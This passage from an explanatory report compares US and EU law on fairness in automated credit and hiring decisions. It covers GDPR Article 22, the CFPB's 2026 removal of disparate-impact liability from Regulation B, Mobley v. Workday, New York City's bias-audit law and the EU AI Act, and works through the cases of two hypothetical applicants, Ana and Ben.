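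The judgment didn't set a percentage of cases in which a lender must follow the score for the score to count as the decision. If a lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below 600, the decision is plainly automated. If its underwriters read those 100 applicants' accounts and lend to 40 of them, the score may be one consideration among several. A lender can therefore avoid Article 22 by giving its staff real discretion, and applicants whom the staff refuse can't use Article 22 to contest the result. That makes sense if the aim is to ensure that someone considers each applicant, but less sense if the aim is to let applicants appeal against mistakes, because human decision-makers make them too.

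A newer EU directive on consumer credit is broader, because it applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. A consumer who is refused credit can ask for an explanation, express a view and request a review. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026. Ana probably could not rely on it, because it protects people who borrow for private purposes and she needs the van for work.

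The European Commission has also proposed rewriting Article 22. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments published in November 2025, would turn the right not to be subject to an automated decision into a list of conditions under which companies may make one. The conditions are much the same as the present exceptions. The main difference is that an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, a critic can argue that an automated refusal is never necessary, since a bank could employ someone to read the application. The rights to human intervention and to contest the decision would stay. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council to become law, so what follows uses the wording that the Court interpreted in 2025.

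### Unequal results without unequal intentions

A lender could refuse most applicants from one ethnic group and still satisfy the rules on reasons and review, as long as it explained each refusal and reviewed it properly. Anti-discrimination law deals with such a pattern of refusals. In American lending it took two forms until 2026. Disparate treatment means intentionally basing a decision on a protected characteristic. Disparate impact, which Regulation B called the "effects test", required no intent to discriminate and had three steps.

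1. The challenger shows that a neutral practice has a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group.
2. The lender can defend the practice by showing that it meets a legitimate business need.
3. The defence fails if the lender could reasonably meet that need as well by less unequal means.

In the earlier example of two groups of 100 applicants, the lender approved 76 people in group A and 55 in group B, of whom 45 would repay and 10 would default. Suppose someone shows that including rent payments, at little cost, would let the lender approve 48 people in group B who would repay and only 9 who would default, without changing anything for group A. The lender would make more good loans and fewer bad ones, so it would struggle to defend its present software at the third step. If it switched, it would still approve 19 fewer people in group B than in group A, and that gap could be lawful.

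Disparate impact is therefore a limited form of distributive fairness. It starts from the distribution of loans and requires lenders to justify inequalities and avoid those that serve no purpose, but it never requires equal approval rates.

### What the CFPB changed in 2026

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April, removed the effects test from Regulation B, which now provides that ECOA does not include the test. The agency had proposed the change the previous November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, the change took effect on 21 July, and the groups that had sued to overturn it did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime.

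The dispute is mainly about whether ECOA's text allows disparate-impact claims, which the Supreme Court has never decided. ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and the other listed characteristics. In 2015 the Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and held that an anti-discrimination law should be read to include them when its text refers to the consequences of actions and this reading fits the law's purpose. The CFPB argues that ECOA's text contains no such language. Its opponents reply that Congress wrote ECOA with the Supreme Court's employment cases in mind. The Senate report of 1976 said that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices, and regulators of both parties read the act that way for almost fifty years.

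The CFPB was also concerned, as a matter of policy, that lenders who feared liability for unequal results would start to consider race and sex when designing their rules, which the act is meant to prevent. But a lender can check whether its software disadvantages women without counting an applicant's sex for or against her.

The change matters more for software than for loan officers, because a court can look for a loan officer's intention to disadvantage Black applicants, but a model has no intentions. The new commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that work as proxies for a protected characteristic, but only if someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on that characteristic. A model can reproduce redlining from local temperatures without anyone intending it.

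The new rule also restricts "special purpose credit programs", one way for lenders to respond to need. Congress allowed lenders to use these programmes to set aside credit for disadvantaged people who would otherwise be refused or get worse terms. Commercial lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. For other protected characteristics, NCLC reports, they must provide evidence that, without the programme, each participant would not have received credit because of that characteristic. The rules for nonprofit organisations' programmes have not changed.

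### What other laws still cover

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other home-related loans, but not over a loan for the van Ana wants to buy. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but a repeal wouldn't overturn the Supreme Court decision that allows these claims.

For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, whether the law prohibits disparate impact depends on the state. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, but not all of these statutes cover disparate impact, and some do so only through regulations or court decisions. NCLC singles out California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York for their strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that credit decisions with a disparate impact may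 still be unlawful there. State courts interpret their own statutes, so the CFPB's reading of ECOA does not bind them. A lender that uses one model nationwide may therefore keep testing it for disparate impact, while one that lends only in a state whose law doesn't cover disparate impact has less reason to.

Two lawsuits could change the federal position again. In the first, before a court in Washington, the parties' last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects this case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. The second lawsuit began in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund.

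The European counterpart is indirect discrimination, which EU directives forbid on grounds of sex and of racial or ethnic origin in access to services, including loans. A neutral rule that puts people of one sex or of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the lender can justify it as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

### The Apple Card complaint

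A lender can pass the tests for discrimination and still treat its customers badly, as an inquiry into the Apple Card showed. In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and published its findings in March 2021.

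The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found no unlawful discrimination, either by disparate treatment or by disparate impact. The bank could explain the decisions people had complained about with factors such as income, debt and credit history. Lenders assess each applicant separately, though many couples had assumed that people who share their finances should get the same limit. A wife who has always used an extra card on her husband's account may have a much thinner credit file than he does.

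The department did criticise the bank and Apple for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, which had damaged people's trust in the decisions. ECOA's requirement to give reasons would not necessarily have helped. An applicant who accepts a card with a low limit has usually suffered no "adverse action" under the Act, so the lender doesn't have to explain the limit. A woman given a twentieth of her husband's credit could therefore have a weaker right to an explanation than someone the bank had refused.

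Although the department found no violation, the complaints were good evidence of an informational failure. They were poor evidence of discrimination, because one couple's credit limits can't establish it. The finding also doesn't show that credit was distributed fairly in every sense. If wives have thinner credit files because of how couples used to arrange their accounts, a lender can follow the law and still pass that disadvantage on. If the same complaint were made today, the department would need New York's own law to examine disparate impact, because Regulation B no longer recognises it.

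### Respect and improper questions

Credit law does little for interactional fairness, but it bans some improper questions. An American lender may not ask an applicant whether she plans to have children, though it may ask how many dependants she has. This ban is close to Bies and Moag's criterion of propriety, and the 2026 changes did not change it.

Regulation B also forbids lenders to discourage people from applying because of a protected characteristic. The old version of this rule covered "acts or practices" as well as words, which could include sending Black customers to a different office to apply. The new version covers only statements and images, and only if the lender knows or should know that they would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of such a characteristic. Encouraging one group to apply no longer counts as discouraging everyone else. Neither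 version stops a lender from being brusque with all applicants, since the rule covers only discrimination.

### Ana's refusal in America and in Europe

The table shows what Ana would get in the United States or in an EU country if her first lender complied fully with the law when it refused her.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | The principal reasons, her score and the key factors behind it | On request, which of her data counted and how they led to the result |
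| Her file | A free copy, and an investigation if she disputes the debt | A copy of her data, and correction of mistakes |
| A person to hear her case | No general right | Yes, if the software decided or the lender drew strongly on the score |
| Unequal results between groups | A federal claim only if the lender intended them; perhaps a state claim | A claim of indirect discrimination by sex or ethnic origin |

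In the United States, Ana's letter might give "amount owed on accounts" as the main reason and name the credit bureau. She could then request her file, find the stranger's debt and have it removed. The lender would not have to tell her how much less debt would have been enough, or why its cut-off is 600. If the lender's calculation ranked another factor first, she might never look at the debts.

In Europe, she might learn less from the refusal itself, because she has to ask for the explanation and the lender normally has a month to answer. But the answer should be fuller, and she could put her case to somebody with the power to change the result. She could show that person proof that the debt isn't hers and her record of paying for fuel and repairs on time.

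Correcting the file would raise Ana's score to 595, but the lender could still refuse her again under either system. An American lender could refuse without hearing anything more from her, while a European lender would need to have a person consider her fuel bills. That person could decide in good faith that the bills were not enough. Neither ECOA nor the GDPR would stop the lender from printing an advertisement for a more expensive loan under the second refusal, although in Europe Ana could tell it to stop using her data for marketing.

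## Which notions of fairness does employment law enforce?

US federal law forbids employers to reject applicants because of race, sex, age, disability and certain other characteristics, but it generally doesn't require them to say why they rejected someone. The letter telling Ben that other candidates were a closer match would therefore be lawful. An American lender that refuses Ana, by contrast, must give her its principal reasons.

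Ben would have more rights if the employer had ordered a background check. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets Ana dispute the stranger's debt, also covers reports that employers buy about applicants. The employer must tell the applicant in a separate document that it wants a report, and get permission. Before rejecting anyone because of the report, it must send them a copy and a summary of their rights. Job applicants therefore get earlier notice than borrowers, who hear about a credit report only after a lender has used it against them.

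### Is a match score a consumer report?

Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are trying to extend these rights to software that ranks applicants. In January 2026 they filed *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Kistler and Bhaumik, 2026) against Eightfold, whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal. Fortune (2026) compared their argument to the rule that credit agencies must tell people what lowered their score.

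1. A "consumer report" is any communication from a consumer reporting agency about someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life that helps to decide whether they get credit, insurance or a job.
2. A consumer reporting agency is a firm that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for payment, in order to supply such reports.
3. Eightfold combines an applicant's CV with data from employers, from public sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and from its own records. It then gives the employer a "Match Score" from 0 to 5.
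4. The score is therefore a consumer report, and applicants are entitled to see it and dispute errors before an employer rejects them.

Kistler has about 19 years' experience in product and project management. She applied for senior product jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and got no interview. She alleges that she received neither the separate disclosure nor a copy of any report. Eightfold disputes the claims. The case was in federal court by April, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

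The third step is the most open to attack. If the software only compares Ben's CV with the job advertisement, it looks like a tool the employer uses to read applications, but if it adds information found elsewhere, it looks more like a private investigator. In 2024 the CFPB published guidance under which a vendor could be a reporting agency if it used data from public sources or other employers. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025, along with its circulars on credit refusals, so the judge will have to interpret the statute without it.

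The statute's history helps the applicants. In the 1970 debates, a member of Congress worried that people's lives would be reduced to "blips" in "a stolid and unthinking machine". A Senate report argued that someone who doesn't know that a report caused a rejection can't "tell his side of the story". The chance to do so is close to what justice researchers later called voice.

Even if Ben won completely, he would get less than Ana already has. If the software had confused him with another man, he could find out and have the record corrected. But his career gap is real, so a right to dispute errors wouldn't remove it. The duty to list the key factors behind a score applies only to credit scores, so he might learn that he scored 2.5 but not why.

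### A hundred applications through one vendor

The other major American case concerns discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used its screening tools and was rejected each time. One of the jobs required nearly the same qualifications as the contract job he already had at Hewlett Packard Enterprise. He sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and he thinks the personality tests he had to take could reveal his mental health problems.

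Chance alone could occasionally produce such a run of rejections. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the applicants cite testimony that employers received over 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If each application had that chance independently of the others, about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. Among a million people who each sent 100 applications, several hundred would have Mobley's record without any discrimination. Mobley therefore needs evidence about how the tools treat whole groups.

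Workday's first defence was that it is not an employer. Federal employment discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed Mobley to proceed on that basis. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that anyone who rejects applicants on employers' behalf must follow the same rules as employers, whether they read CVs themselves or write software that ranks them.

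The judge tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knows that its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers using it don't. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they didn't know, and without agency liability the vendor wouldn't be either. This seems a good reason to make vendors liable as agents. An applicant can't be expected to find out which of two companies made the decision, especially when each can blame the other.

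### The vendor's features and the employer's settings

Vendors are not liable for everything their customers do. Proskauer, a law firm, describes the judge's example of an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort and filter applicants in a discriminatory way. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its software takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The court made this distinction in July 2024 and applied it again in May 2025 (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*).

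If the employer Ben applied to set a filter that rejects anyone with more than six months out of work, the filter is the employer's own act. If the vendor's model learned from past hiring to rank people with gaps like Ben's lower, the vendor may be liable as well. Many real systems will combine choices by the employer with rankings by the vendor's model. For example, the model may score each application while the employer sets the threshold below which nobody reads one. Workday says that its customers control how they sort and reject applicants, and a jury may have to decide how much the employer and the vendor each contributed to the result.

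In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join the age discrimination claim. Applicants qualify if, since 24 September 2020, Workday's AI has scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and either the employer received the result or the application was automatically rejected. One of the tools at issue compares the skills on a CV with those in the job advertisement and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The parties still had to settle whether "good" counts as a recommendation.

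Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period, and that many of the applicants were not qualified. The judge answered that applicants who may have been harmed should not be denied notice because there are so many of them. Applicants also did not need to show at this stage that they would have got the job, since the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. On this view, a person can suffer a legal wrong from an unfair procedure even if they would also have been rejected under a fair one. To claim damages, however, applicants may have to show that they were qualified.

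### What the court decided in 2026

The court made several further rulings in 2026, none of them on whether the tools discriminate. On 6 March it held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Two federal appeals courts had held the opposite, in 2016 and 2019. Neither decision binds a court in California, but a higher court could still agree with them. The question is therefore less settled than Bussing suggests in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, which treats it as an easy one that courts resolved long ago. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that the judge refused in July to let Workday appeal the point immediately.

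The ruling of 22 June matters more to someone like Ben. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the judge refused to dismiss a claim that the software can screen people out through "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in their employment history. If Ben had taken the year off for cancer treatment, penalizing him for the gap might amount to disability discrimination, even if the software had no information about his health. The judge decided only that this claim may go forward. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also let applicants who live outside California pursue claims under its law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there.

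Workday did better in the dispute over evidence. The applicants wanted its internal bias tests and its customers' data on applicants. The court held that the tests of the skill-matching tool were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. As Strydom recounts, it also found that the applicant data belong to the employers, who keep them in accounts Workday may not freely open. The applicants may therefore have to collect data from many employers to show a pattern that appears only in the combined data.

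| Question | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a vendor be liable as the employers' agent? | Yes, if employers delegated hiring decisions to its tools, which the applicants must still prove |
| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | The judge rejected this claim |
| Can applicants challenge an unintended disparity by age? | Yes in this court, though a higher court may disagree |
| Do the tools disadvantage Black, female, older or disabled applicants? | Undecided; Workday denies it |
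| Can the case proceed as a full class action? | The court will hear arguments on 9 March 2027 |

### Disparate impact without a federal enforcer

Mobley's claim about race relies on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law against discrimination at work. In 1971 the Supreme Court interpreted Title VII to cover disparate impact, in a case about a power company that required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that didn't need them. Congress added the doctrine to the statute in 1991. The test has the same three steps as the effects test in credit law had, and an employer can defend a practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

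Disparate-impact liability is written into Title VII, so no agency can remove it the way the CFPB could remove the effects test from its own regulation. The federal government has instead stopped enforcing that part of the statute. In an executive order of 23 April 2025, President Trump announced a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints under Title VII, had already taken down its guidance on hiring software. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC was about to close its remaining disparate-impact complaints.

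Applicants can still sue, as Mobley has, but they lose an investigator who can demand an employer's records. This loss matters more with software than with a height or diploma requirement, which everybody can read in the advertisement. Ben doesn't know that the software marks him down for his gap, let alone how many women it has marked down for theirs.

Age claims are also easier for employers to defeat. An employer accused of disadvantaging older applicants need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, an easier standard to meet than business necessity. The largest part of the Workday case so far is an age claim, so it relies on one of the weaker protections.

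### New York City's bias audit

New York City tried to solve the problem of evidence by requiring employers to publish information about bias in their automated hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law covers tools that replace the employer's judgement or substantially assist it.

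The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, as under the four-fifths guideline. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 may publish it and keep using the tool, though it would risk a lawsuit.

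Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs like Ben's. A tenth of the men and three-tenths of the women have a career gap. The software shortlists 30 per cent of applicants without a gap and 10 per cent of those with one.

| | Without a gap | With a gap | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 135 of 450 | 5 of 50 | 140 of 500 (28%) |
| Women | 105 of 350 | 15 of 150 | 120 of 500 (24%) |

The audit doesn't show that a gap cuts anyone's chances by two-thirds, and its published ratio for women, 24 ÷ 28 or 0.86, would reassure most readers. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool predicts good work. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability, so a tool could pass it comfortably and still do everything Mobley alleges on those two grounds.

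The law also requires the employer to tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The employer may give this notice in the job advertisement or on its careers page. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. Candidates can ask what kind of data the tool uses and where the data come from. Nobody has to tell Ben afterwards why he was ranked low.

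Few employers seem to comply. In 2024 Lucas Wright and his co-authors reported that they had checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18 and notices from 13. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool assists its judgement enough for the law to apply.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. The responsible department mostly waited for complaints and had received two in about two years. Its staff reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about automated hiring tools were misdirected. Relying on complaints suits this law poorly because the applicants with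 the most to complain about are those whose employer never told them about the tool.

### Other American states

States differ on whether an unintended disparity is unlawful. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using zip codes as a proxy for one. Employers there must also tell applicants when they use AI in hiring. A Texas law that took effect on the same day instead forbids AI systems designed with the intent to discriminate, and provides that a disparity alone does not prove that intent.

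California has gone furthest, through regulations under two existing laws. Its civil rights rules on automated hiring, which took effect in October 2025, make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant when an applicant sues. They also require employers to keep their data for four years. Holland & Hart notes that vendors may count as employers' agents under California's law, as Mobley argues they do under federal law.

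The state's privacy rules come closer to procedural and informational fairness. From 1 January 2027, larger businesses that let software replace human judgement in hiring must tell applicants beforehand and, on request, explain how the software reached its result in their case. Applicants can also opt out, unless the business lets them appeal to a person with the authority to reverse the decision. In hiring, a business also doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it uses the software only to assess people's ability to do the job and the software works without unlawful discrimination. The rules don't apply if a person who understands the software's output makes the decision. This exception is sensible because employers can qualify for it by doing what many applicants want, provided somebody checks that the person isn't simply approving the software's result.

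### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates automated hiring and credit systems without waiting for a complaint. It classes software as high-risk if it filters job applications, evaluates candidates or assesses people's creditworthiness. The company that makes such a system must examine its training data for bias, test its accuracy, and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer or lender that uses it must assign the oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

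Article 14 lists what an overseer must be able to do, including understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to defer to it, and override its output. This partly answers Green's objection that oversight policies take human competence for granted. But a recruiter with the authority to overrule the software may never do so, and the Act doesn't entitle Ben to have her look at his particular application.

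Two other provisions concern information. Employers must tell applicants when a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them. Article 86 also lets people demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the data protection rules on automated decisions, Article 86 covers decisions that a person makes with the software's help, so it would still apply if a recruiter glanced at Ben's low ranking and rejected him herself.

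The AI Act also benefits Ana because, unlike the EU's consumer credit directive, it covers credit assessments of any natural person, whatever the loan is for. Her lender must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, which private employers do not have to do. The Act does not classify software for detecting financial fraud as high-risk.

None of the main duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Article 86 keeps the August 2026 date, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is among the postponed provisions, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before December 2027. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their makers change the design significantly, so an employer could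 keep using old software for some time.

### Is anyone entitled to respectful treatment?

Employment law enforces respectful treatment mainly by banning intrusive questions. Before making a job offer, American employers may not ask about disabilities or require a medical examination. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that a personality test designed partly to reveal mental illness was such an examination, even though the employer said it was interested only in personality. The same reasoning could apply to software that infers depression from a questionnaire.

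The AI Act contains the clearest rule of this kind. Since February 2025 it has prohibited employers from using AI to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. A European employer therefore can't use software to measure Ben's nervousness while he talks about forklifts. The ban applies however accurate the software is, so it is a judgement about propriety. It doesn't cover software that infers his mood from the words he types, because those words aren't biometric data.

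The Act also has a rule on truthfulness, which requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that it is clear they are talking to a machine. This would cover an AI interviewer. No comparable rule stops an employer from telling an applicant that it was "impressed" by an application that no person read.

Ontario, Canada, comes closest to requiring ordinary courtesy. Since January 2026, employers with 25 or more employees have had to tell applicants within 45 days of an interview whether they have made a hiring decision. This rule wouldn't help Ben, because he never got an interview.

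### Ben's claims in New York and in the EU

If Ben lived in New York City, he could demand to know before he applied whether software would rank him and what it would assess. He could read the bias audit, ask about the data, and request a different process, though the employer could refuse that request. He could not demand a reason for the decision or insist that a person read his application. If the software's maker had added data from other sources and Kistler's argument succeeded, he could also demand a copy of the maker's report before the employer rejected him.

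If Ben spent the missing year nursing his father, his best claim in New York might be that a penalty for career gaps disproportionately harms caregivers. The city's human rights law protects caregivers, including people who look after a disabled parent, and allows claims of disparate impact. He would have to persuade a court that the protection covers past care, and he would need figures that only the employer and its vendor have.

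In the EU, Ben could now use his data protection rights to find out how his data led to the ranking, and to have a person reconsider the decision if the software in effect made it. The AI Act would add a right to an explanation if a recruiter decided with the software's help. Ben could also claim indirect discrimination. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that the ban on indirect discrimination can protect an employee who cares for a disabled child, and a court might extend that reasoning to a son who nursed his father. EU applicants similarly lack evidence, but in 2012 the Court held that an employer's refusal to disclose any information can count towards a presumption of discrimination. An employer that didn't answer Ben would therefore face a legal risk that it wouldn't face in New York.

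Suppose the European employer answers honestly that it prefers supervisors with unbroken careers. Ben may well be right to argue that his year away has no bearing on running a warehouse, but the employer generally doesn't have to show that the preference is relevant to the job unless it disadvantages a group the law protects.
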